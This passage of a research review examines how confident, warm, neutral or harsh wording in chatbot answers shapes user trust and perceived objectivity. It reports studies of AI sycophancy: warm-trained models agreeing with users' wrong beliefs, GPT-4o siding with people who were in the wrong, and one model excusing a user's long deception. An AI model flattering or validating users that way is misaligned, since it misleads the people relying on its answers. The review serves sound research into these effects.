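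Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny but does not change trust. The study may have been too small to detect a change in trust. Among people who read flawed explanations, average trust was 1.99 for those who noticed the error and 3.12 for those who missed it. Even if noticing the error caused that whole difference, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of people who noticed it would raise average trust by only about 0.11. The study found a difference in trust of 0.14 between hedged and confident wording, which it could not distinguish from chance.

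The subject may also have limited the effect on agreement. Readers have their own views on moral questions and can use them to accept or reject a verdict. Few people know the capital of Kiribati or the answer to a difficult medical question, so the AI's apparent confidence can influence them more on those questions.

### More certainty is not always better

In some experiments, people have more confidence in an AI's answers when its wording is more confident. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people's confidence in the answers rose at each step as the wording of the explanations went from low to medium to high confidence.

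In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice meant to resemble a language model's. Advice that expressed medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better play than advice that expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

How to interpret this result depends on what "medium" uncertainty means. The researchers' summary of the project says it was "expressed in plain text". If this means advice with no mention of confidence, players preferred a plain statement to both doubt and insistence, which would match the high reliance on plain openings in the study by Rathi and colleagues. If it means a mild hedge, players preferred advice with a little doubt. On either reading, the most certain wording was not the most trusted. The game may have contributed to this. A Codenames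 clue can fit several words, so players may find certainty about a guess misplaced.

Information about uncertainty can also have no detectable effect on trust. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a video of a first responder using a chatbot in an emergency. Some learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and some of these also saw colours marking the more certain parts of its answers. Neither significantly changed trust, which averaged between 4.71 and 4.97 on a seven-point scale. But only 48% to 63% of the people who received the information remembered receiving it. The experiment did not test verbal hedges, which may be harder to overlook when they open an answer.

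### Does a hedge seem honest?

Hedging might make a chatbot seem less competent but more honest. If so, the two effects could cancel out in an overall trust rating. Kim and colleagues' measure of trust could hide such effects because it averaged responses to six statements about the system's trustworthiness, which the researchers take to include ability, goodwill and integrity. The averages were 3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones, and the differences were not significant.

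Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes an experiment in which three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark measured these qualities separately. Twenty-four people answered 20 yes-or-no trivia questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot used four styles, in which it sounded either confident or uncertain and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants rated it on five-point scales after each style.

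Both confident styles averaged 3.40 for competence, and the uncertain "I" averaged 2.75. This supports the idea that confident wording seems more competent, at least when compared with first-person hedges. For integrity, the uncertain "I" averaged 3.52 and the uncertain "system" 3.03, but both of those styles are hedged. The students found no significant evidence that a hedged style scored higher on integrity than a confident one. They recruited their participants through their own networks, and a sample of 24 could easily miss a moderate effect.

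The interviews offer better support for the idea that hedges seem honest. According to Witten, one participant said of the chatbot, "It felt honest when it said 'I'm not sure'". Another lost trust immediately if it was too assertive. Some participants disliked confident answers without supporting evidence. Others reacted badly to any sign of doubt and wanted a straight answer. Because these opposite reactions can offset each other, an average may show little change even if most participants reacted strongly.

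Blunt people are usually thought to seem honest because what they say could count against them. The same reasoning could apply to hedges. Admitting doubt makes a speaker look less competent, so it should seem sincere, while a confident answer has no downside for a chatbot until someone finds a mistake in it. A hedged answer could therefore seem more honest than a blunt one.

Users will draw that conclusion only if they think the hedge is sincere. In Kim and colleagues' two hedged groups, 102 of the 186 participants thought the system hedged because it could not answer the question, for instance because it found nothing or found conflicting information. A few thought it hedged to appear thoughtful, to protect its credibility or to avoid liability. To these users, a hedge could look evasive, like the deliberately vague answers that Anthropic's constitution counts as dishonest.

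### Effects on the four verdicts

Confident wording most clearly affects what people believe. People rely more on answers that open confidently than on those that open with doubt, agree less with an AI that says "I'm not sure", and report fewer errors in assertive text. The experiments that found these effects used different methods and subjects. The size of the effect depends on how much people already know, whether they can check the answer, and what a hedge usually means in their language. Much of the effect seems to come from not expressing doubt, since people sometimes rely on a plain statement at least as much as on an emphatic one.

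Heavy hedging makes people like an answer less. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, while assertive ones scored only slightly above the baseline. First-person hedges made people less inclined to use Kim and colleagues' search engine, but impersonal hedges did not. The Codenames players were less satisfied with the most certain advice than with moderately certain advice. A developer who wants higher ratings therefore has a reason to remove hedges from answers, but less reason to add words that express certainty, such as "definitely".

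The evidence does not show that confident wording makes a chatbot seem more honest. The only separate ratings of integrity come from the 24 people in the Aalborg experiment, where the clearest remarks about honesty came from people who liked hearing the chatbot admit doubt. Someone who finds a confident answer more believable may think the chatbot knows the subject but have no view on whether it is sincere.

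None of these experiments measured whether the AI seemed neutral. The moral verdicts in Park and colleagues' study come closest to disputed questions, but participants rated only their agreement and trust. "The evidence clearly favours the tax" might sound objective to a reader who supports the tax and partisan to an opponent. To find out, researchers would have to vary the confidence of such statements and ask readers on both sides to rate their neutrality.

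## Warm, neutral and harsh tone

A warm answer offers sympathy, praise or encouragement. A neutral answer leaves these out, and a harsh one also criticises the user or gives orders. Researchers can isolate warmth more easily than hedging, because deleting "What a shame about the loaf!" from an answer leaves the advice as it was, while changing the hedging changes how much the answer claims. If people take a cooler tone as a sign of honesty or objectivity, they should rate cooler answers higher on those qualities. Such ratings wouldn't show whether cooler chatbots deserve more trust, which depends on whether they make fewer mistakes.

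### Reactions to a friendly chatbot

People tend to enjoy talking to a friendly chatbot more than to a direct one. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was warm and encouraging with 155 of them, and brief and task-focused with the other 157. Both versions gave the same step-by-step route. On a questionnaire about how satisfying the conversation was, with possible scores from 19 to 133, the friendly chatbot averaged 101.9 and the direct one 95.9. Participants did not find either version significantly more natural or more helpful. The researchers did not measure trust or perceived objectivity.

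Among people using the friendly chatbot, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% of those using the direct one. Tone may not explain the difference, because the friendly version also repeated instructions when users seemed confused. Another 158 people, who had written directions instead of a chatbot, did best, so users did not need warmth to succeed.

Someone who likes a chatbot might check its answers less. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this with 199 people, who answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional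 words and emojis, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked the answers or how many questions they got right. But compared with the neutral version, it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though neither that result nor the effect across all answers quite reached statistical significance. The researchers conclude that warmth nudges people into accepting a chatbot's mistakes, but it may make them slightly more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot suggests. The experiment measured reliance and general trust in chatbots, but not whether people thought this one was honest or objective.

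In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found a different pattern when the chatbot argued for a position. They had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same arguments with everyone. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and whether it related its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

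The neutral assistant that made no personal references lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or personal references alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both was not significantly less persuasive than one with neither. Tone had no detectable effect on decisions. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% in each group rejected it after the conversation.

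One possible explanation is that the neutral assistant seemed cold but competent, while praise made the warm one seem to be trying to persuade. Seeing an assistant as trying to persuade is close to a judgment about its objectivity, but the researchers did not ask participants about objectivity. They measured emotional trust and trust in the assistant's competence, and found no significant effect of warmth on either. The warm and personalised answers were also easier to read. Once they accounted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant.

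Both experiments compared a chatbot that seemed fairly warm with one that seemed warmer, so neither tested a cold chatbot. On seven-point scales, participants rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.78 in the trivia experiment and 4.49 in the flood experiment, both above the midpoint.

### The machine heuristic

Plain, impersonal prose may also seem objective because it reminds readers that they are dealing with a machine. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are accurate and impartial. The reasoning is that a machine has no feelings to protect and no side to take, so its output must be unbiased. Chatbot users already know that they are dealing with a machine, but a chatty style may make them less aware of it.

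This explanation requires people to find impersonal prose machine-like and to think that machine-like sources are impartial. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants described formal or concise answers as machine-like, and one compared them to well-written passages in a textbook. Some participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) held the second belief. One who disliked humanlike text wrote that "AI systems should remain objective first", and another turned to AI only for a balanced evaluation of facts. But a participant who favoured humanlike text said that it made them very confident about the answer. These remarks show that some people hold each belief, but not how common the beliefs are or whether a less warm answer earns a higher rating for objectivity.

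The best-known behavioural evidence comes from four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, described in Georgia Tech's news release *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's response and decided whether to change their answer. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answer. In another, participants used a voice agent while making moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more.

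The release attributes this gap to automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. Researchers usually use that term for following automated advice too readily, and the belief that machines are more objective is closer to Sundar's heuristic. The release reports no ratings of objectivity, so the experiments may not have measured whether participants held this belief. People might also follow a robotic agent because they expect it to know more trivia. In the first experiment, those who found the agent humanlike may have differed from the others in ways that affected how easily they changed their minds.

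A third experiment gives the explanation some indirect support. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Those paired with a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those paired with a robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate. If people see motives behind a humanlike agent's moves, they may also suspect motives behind its advice. In the last experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either agent.

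The pattern did not recur in an experiment on medical self-diagnosis. *What's the Difference?* (2026) compared a humanlike voice with a machine-like one, and participants perceived the two differently on seven of eight measures. The AI had a large effect on whether people changed their diagnosis, how their confidence shifted and how long they took to respond, but the choice of voice made no significant difference to any of these. The AI's effect on confidence was 1.01 points, while the estimated difference between the voices was 0.05. The experiment varied how the AI sounded and did not test how people respond to impersonal wording.

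Designing a persona to be objective may not make people trust it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an "objective" persona less than an ordinary one, though the personas also differed in how readily they agreed with users.

### When a chatbot is harsh

Leaving out friendly remarks is different from telling users off. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eating a burger and fries or watering plants with a hosepipe. One chatbot told them they should not do it and what they should do instead. A polite one suggested they might consider an alternative. A third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

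The direct chatbot provoked more reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, and left users less inclined to follow its advice. People were most willing to follow the polite chatbot, although they found it dull. These results measure persuasion and irritation, not which chatbot seemed most honest. The direct replies were also orders, but a chatbot could be just as blunt by stating how much salt a meal contains and leaving the decision to the user.

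Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rea and colleagues in which robots encouraged people to exercise. People thought the polite robots were friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while the impolite ones made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. This is some evidence that politeness can make a machine seem less sincere. But flattery has an obvious use in encouraging exercise, and people may be less suspicious of a polite answer about mould.

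Perceived objectivity matters most when a text argues for one side. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) gave people AI-written arguments that always supported the same side of a disputed question, such as whether children should have homework. Participants read some arguments in a neutral tone (defined by the researchers as objective, factual and emotionally restrained) and others in a different tone. Tone affected their responses, which included how far they agreed, how confident they were and how much they thought they knew. The restrained tone might have made these one-sided arguments seem balanced, but the researchers did not measure that.

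There may not yet be an experiment that varies an AI's harshness and asks people how objective it seems. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) asked participants to rate a chatbot's objectivity from 1 to 7, but it varied whether the chatbot flattered them and carried a warning, not how harsh it was. Research on human reviewers doesn't settle what such an experiment would find. Amabile's readers thought harsh book reviewers more expert, while Kim and Goodman's shoppers found negative reviewers less credible.

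### Are cooler models more accurate?

Human writers often soften the truth to be kind, so a language model that learns to write warmly might learn to do the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in a warmer style while preserving their content. They then trained the models on the rewritten answers and compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

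The warm models' error rates averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models', which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The increase was largest in medicine (8.6 points) and smallest in trivia (4.9 points). Adding a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question changed the size of this difference.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
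|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Some of the damage was therefore sycophancy, since the warm models were more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. They also made more errors when the user had expressed no belief, so agreement is not the whole explanation. Most of them had not lost much general ability either. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell. The warm models' answers were shorter, but accounting for length only reduced the average gap to 6.99 points.

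These results show that warmth training made the models worse, but not that coldness makes them better. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. GPT-4o and Qwen-32b stayed close to their original accuracy, while Llama-70b improved slightly. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and 79% of those differences were statistically significant.

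Coldness therefore mostly avoided a loss of accuracy rather than improving it. Llama-70b did improve, so some models may gain from coldness, but one model out of three is weak support for a general rule. A person choosing between the warm and cold versions of one of these models would do well to pick the cold one. They would have much less reason to prefer the cold version to the original. Tone is an even weaker guide to choosing between companies' chatbots, which differ in many other ways that affect accuracy.

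Warmth may also not be the only cause of the errors, since Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold training answers may have differed in other ways. When they made three models warmer with an instruction instead of training, the losses were smaller and less consistent, though they still reached 14 percentage points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. All five models date from 2024, and companies may have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim says people should not conclude that warmth is bad or that they should ask for colder chatbots.

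*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) examines the idea that a model can be warm without distorting the truth. It compares eight sets of instructions, from one that bans emotional language to one that puts emotional connection above everything else. One proposed alternative allows a sentence or two of sympathy for an upset user but forbids agreeing with incorrect claims to be supportive. This may be sensible for a developer, but it makes the cause of any improvement harder to identify. If the model answers accurately, the explicit ban on agreeing with incorrect claims may be responsible, and the model might have done as well with that ban and no sympathy.

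### "Brutally honest" prompts

The same difficulty arises when users tell a chatbot to be harsh in the hope of getting the truth. Amanda Caswell's Tom's Guide article *I tested the the 'Potato' prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* describes a prompt that makes a chatbot drop its helpful persona and act as a "Hostile Critic" whenever she types "potato" before an idea. The chatbot must find three holes in the logic, two unsupported assumptions and one counter-argument she has not addressed. The prompt ends with the instruction "Do not be polite. Be precise."

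Caswell tested Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on a plan to sell pizza that tastes like cold leftovers. Claude attacked the whole idea, arguing that nobody can manufacture the appeal of a leftover slice. Gemini raised practical problems such as preservatives and fears about food safety. ChatGPT objected that people already get leftover pizza free, but added that the product might work as a premium snack. Caswell judged Claude the harshest and recommended it to readers who want an honest opinion without sugar coating. She thought ChatGPT's suggestion was meant to spare her ego, although it may have been sincere business advice.

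Her comparison measured harshness, and nobody checked which criticisms were correct. The prompt also asks for three faults, so a chatbot that follows it will list three whether the plan is sound or hopeless. The list is therefore weak evidence of how good the plan is. The chatbot isn't deceiving anyone by being hostile, because the user asked for it, but the user would be mistaken to treat the result as the chatbot's honest overall opinion of the plan.

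The prompt may still be useful, because a request for specific weaknesses can bring out objections that a general request for feedback would not, but users could make that request politely. No one appears to have tested whether "brutally honest" prompts improve accuracy. To find out what the hostility adds, researchers would have to give a model sound and flawed arguments, ask for criticism in both a polite and a hostile tone, and count the real faults it found and the false ones it invented. The cold models in the Oxford study are only loosely comparable, because they were trained to be neutral, not hostile. If a chatbot normally agrees with users too readily, an instruction to criticise might correct some of its errors, but it might also lead the chatbot to reject true claims.

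Studies in which the user is rude to the model address a different question, which is whether the tone of a request affects the correctness of the answer. A model can reply courteously to an insult, so even if rude questions produced more correct answers, that would not show that harsh answers are more accurate than gentle ones.

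## Agreement and perceived neutrality

People may call an answer objective because they agree with it, whatever its tone. Suppose a chatbot writes, "A carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions. The usual objections are weak." If only supporters of the tax rated this answer, and they called it objective, a researcher might wrongly attribute their ratings to its blunt wording rather than to their agreement with it.

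If plain wording makes an answer seem objective, readers on both sides of an issue should rate it as more objective than a gentler answer with the same content. If agreement matters more, ratings should depend mainly on whether readers already agree with the answer, and little on tone. Tone could also affect how readers interpret agreement, since a compliment may make them suspect that the chatbot agrees only to please them.

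### One text, two audiences

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed the same AI answers to people who disagreed with one another. Each of 7,434 Americans gave a position on four disputed policies, from a set of 20 that included gun control and the death penalty, and then read one answer on each. Some answers argued for one side only. The researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write these in a "declarative tone", stating arguments as facts and leaving out disclaimers. Other answers gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended by describing the trade-offs. The researchers kept the answers to about 150 words and removed bold type and headings, so that readers would respond to the politics rather than the layout.

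Participants said how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these answers to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval from people on the more liberal side of the issue | Approval from people on the more conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
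| Gives both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Written without instructions about sides | 0.72 | 0.60 |

People who shared the position of a one-sided, declarative answer rated it more than a quarter of the scale higher than opponents rated the same text. General distrust of AI on one side can't explain this gap, because both sides approved of the balanced answers about equally. The declarative tone was not enough to win opponents' approval, but the experiment does not show what the tone contributed, because nobody rated a gentler version of the one-sided answers.

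People can approve of an answer without thinking it objective, but Stray and colleagues also asked whether each answer was fair. On average, people rated an answer that argued only for their own side as at least as fair as the balanced one, with a difference of 2% or less. The researchers separately asked whether the answer was "biased against my view", but this question doesn't measure whether people notice bias in their favour.

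Ratings of approval, fairness, bias and the other qualities tended to rise and fall together. The researchers compare this with older studies of news, in which readers' judgments of accuracy, fairness, honesty and objectivity were so closely related that they seemed to measure the same thing. When people rate an AI's honesty or neutrality in a survey, their answers may therefore partly reflect whether they agree with it.

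In their written comments, participants did distinguish a neutral tone from balanced content. Many who liked a one-sided answer praised its neutral tone without describing its content as balanced. The researchers used an AI model to sort the comments on highly rated answers. Participants praised a calm, respectful and neutral tone in 78% of the comments on one-sided answers and 88% of those on balanced ones. They praised the presentation of both sides in 14% of the comments on one-sided answers and 66% of those on balanced ones.

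Individual comments show that people can react very differently to blunt remarks. One person liked Grok's answer on gun control because it stated its position "without trying to sugar-coat it". Another thought Claude's answer on birthright citizenship seemed biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Some people also objected to balanced answers. One reader of the balanced answer on school vouchers replied that there were not two sides to consider. On abortion, people on the conservative side gave the balanced answer 26% less approval than the answer that argued their side. These reactions resemble the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

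### Slant in the reader's favour

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that people often notice a slant towards their own party, so agreement cannot fully explain perceived neutrality. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans which way the answers leaned. The participants compared answers head to head, without knowing which models had written them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

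On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. The researchers repeated the study with newer models in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans again saw more left-wing slant, but Democrats saw it in three of the five major models.

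The difference between the parties fits the idea that people see answers they agree with as more neutral, since both parties judged the same answers. But many Democrats recognised a slant that presumably favoured their own side. The task may have helped them notice it, because the researchers asked directly about political slant and supplied a second answer for comparison. Someone using a chatbot normally sees one answer and has no particular reason to look for slant. A Democrat can also think an answer leans towards the Democrats and still consider it correct, so perceiving a slant is not quite the same as perceiving a lack of objectivity.

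The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. One original answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had called for an end to the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and participants saw this as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no widespread consensus. Across the study, the neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". People found these answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. The perceived left-wing slant fell most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab.

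These answers were less blunt than the originals because they took no side and expressed more ambivalence. They also contained different arguments, so the wording may explain little of the improvement. Still, the result does not support the idea that blunt answers on political questions seem more neutral. Hall told Harrison that people might even see a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as a sign of bias. The researchers planned to study questions where the facts are clear.

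Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality, and concludes that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. This seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues, whose participants gave the highest approval to answers that argued their own side, possibly because Hall classified answers as slanted or unslanted by how people judged them. Someone who likes an answer because they agree with it may also call it unslanted, which would then count as evidence that people like unslanted answers. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers would be one-sided.

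An answer can also look neutral without being accurate. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that individuals could decide for themselves. This reply took no side, even though the question has an obvious answer.

### Chatbots that argue with users

In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot responds to what users say, so they can tell whether it agrees with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied such conversations in three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first gave their views on an issue such as gun control and said how certain they were. They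 then talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one given neither instruction.

People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeable ones, and became more extreme and more certain in their views after talking to them. Talking to the disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme and less certain.

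People were right to call the disagreeable chatbots biased, because the researchers had told them to oppose whatever the user believed, regardless of the evidence. The agreeable chatbots also chose their side regardless of the evidence, but people failed to notice. Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided presentation of facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore strengthen someone's views by selecting facts, with little open flattery to reveal its bias.

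This is the clearest evidence against the idea that a chatbot seems objective when it tells people they are wrong. But it comes from political arguments, where people may assume that a chatbot that challenges them supports the other side. People who ask for advice about their own conduct might react differently, because they may want an outsider to tell them whether they behaved badly.

### Advice about personal conflicts

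*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on AI advice that takes the user's side. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a disapproving one based on the forum users' arguments.

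The researchers also varied the tone. Some participants read a reply in a neutral, machine-like style, while others read the same content written as if by a close friend. This lets the experiment compare agreement and tone more directly than most studies do.

In the second experiment, 801 people read the neutral replies, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how many points an approving reply raised or lowered ratings on seven-point scales, compared with a disapproving one.

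| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or AI adviser | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Tone had no significant effect on either judgment, and it did not significantly change the effect of agreement. Approving replies convinced people about as well in neutral prose as in friendly prose. People also rated the approving replies as better and trusted their source more in all three experiments.

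Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" in their written comments. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people used such descriptions about equally often for the approving and disapproving AI. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* concludes that users could not tell when the AI was being too agreeable. Similar numbers of comments are weaker evidence than similar ratings, because most people do not write down every quality they notice. But if telling people they were wrong made an AI seem much more objective, the disapproving AI should have received more of these comments.

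By contrast, Rathje and colleagues found that people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. The method may explain part of the difference, because a direct question about bias can reveal suspicions that people would not mention unprompted. The subject probably matters too. Someone who is told that they treated a friend badly cannot easily attribute the criticism to the adviser's politics, and may already suspect that it is true. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, which left people more room for doubt. No experiment has compared political and personal disagreement using the same question about objectivity, so these explanations remain untested.

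Believing that an adviser is objective may also make its approval more persuasive. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Among those who thought the adviser more objective, its approval did more to strengthen their belief that they were right and to reduce their willingness to make amends. However, the researchers did not control how objective the adviser seemed, and some participants may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

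The same experiment suggests that people do not trust an adviser's integrity more when they think it is a machine. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its author about 1.09 points higher on "moral trust", on a scale from 0 to 7, than those who thought an AI had written the same reply. The machine heuristic may still lead people to see an AI as impartial, but in this experiment it did not make the AI seem more honest than a person.

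None of the three experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The results therefore show how approval compares with disapproval, but not how much each differs from a reply that takes no position. The tendency to read neutrality as approval also suggests that a chatbot that merely declines to criticise can seem to be on the user's side.

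### When neutral prose makes agreement convincing

Tone did not change people's judgments of their own conduct, but it did affect what they thought of the AI. Cheng and colleagues' closest measure of perceived honesty was moral trust, which combines ratings of whether the AI is truthful, genuine, moral and considerate, and whether it has integrity and goodwill. Agreement raised moral trust in the first experiment, but the size of the increase depended on tone.

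The preprint's regression figures suggest that moral trust was about 0.61 points higher for neutral approval, 0.41 higher for warm disapproval and 0.39 higher for warm approval than for neutral disapproval. This rough reconstruction assumes that neutral disapproval was the baseline, as the reported averages suggest. The bluntest of the four advisers, which disapproved without warmth, therefore earned the least moral trust. Agreement raised trust in the neutral adviser but made almost no difference to trust in the warm one. These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 7, and the score includes consideration and goodwill, which a neutral critic may seem to lack even if people think it truthful.

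Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when they asked about sincerity more directly. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot first described benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. After that, it gave some participants arguments for their side only and continued to give others both sides. Its tone was either complimentary, with remarks such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

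Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity using three statements: that its responses felt artificial, that it seemed insincere, and that it was pretending to please users. The researchers reversed the scores, so higher numbers on the seven-point scale mean participants found the chatbot more authentic.

| Chatbot's tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |
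| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |

When the chatbot's tone was neutral, it seemed more authentic if it adapted to the user than if it stayed balanced. When it gave compliments, it seemed more authentic if it stayed balanced. One man who had talked to the neutral, adaptive chatbot thought it agreed with him because he was making good points, not because it was programmed to. Of those who received both compliments and agreement, 26 were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". It seems that praise made these people look for a motive behind the agreement, and that in a neutral tone, agreement could pass as the chatbot's own assessment.

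The evidence for this pattern is weak. The combined effect of tone and agreement was statistically significant, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in authenticity that other factors left unexplained. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither the 0.38-point gap in the neutral tone nor the 0.48-point gap with compliments would clearly differ from chance on its own.

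Participants may also have barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being warm, friendly and complimentary, and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as statistically significant, although their standard errors would not normally support that. Participants felt more of a human presence with the complimentary chatbot (4.10 against 3.56), which suggests that the instructions had some effect. But the neutral chatbot also used more formal language, so the compliments may not have been the only cause.

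Authenticity is closer to perceived honesty than to perceived objectivity. A chatbot that sincerely favoured one side could strike people as both authentic and biased. The experiment is also a poor test of bluntness, because its neutral chatbot was not harsh and its balanced one did not tell people they were wrong. Sun and Wang left out a hostile tone because they were studying excessive agreement, and because developers train commercial chatbots to avoid hostility. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

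Commercial models can also agree with users in neutral prose without researchers instructing them to. Stanford University describes a reply to a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The AI called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It neither flattered the user nor said outright that they were right. A reader who looks for warmth or praise as signs of sycophancy would probably miss the sycophancy in this reply.

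### Contradicting the user, or someone else

None of these experiments found that people considered a chatbot more objective when it contradicted them. In political conversations, they saw such a chatbot as biased, and in personal advice, they called it objective about as often as one that approved of them. Some people still praise blunt AI for telling hard truths, possibly because those truths challenge someone else's views. For example, when a chatbot calls the objections to a carbon tax weak, a supporter of the tax can admire its bluntness without having to change their own mind.

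Research on impolite politicians fits this account. In the study by Rosenblum and colleagues, the conservatives who trusted the impolite senator more were reading blunt remarks about immigrants, not about themselves.

To test whether bluntness itself makes an answer seem objective, researchers would have to show people on both sides of an issue blunt and gentle versions of the same answers. If it does, even people who disagree with an answer should rate the blunt version as more objective than the gentle one.

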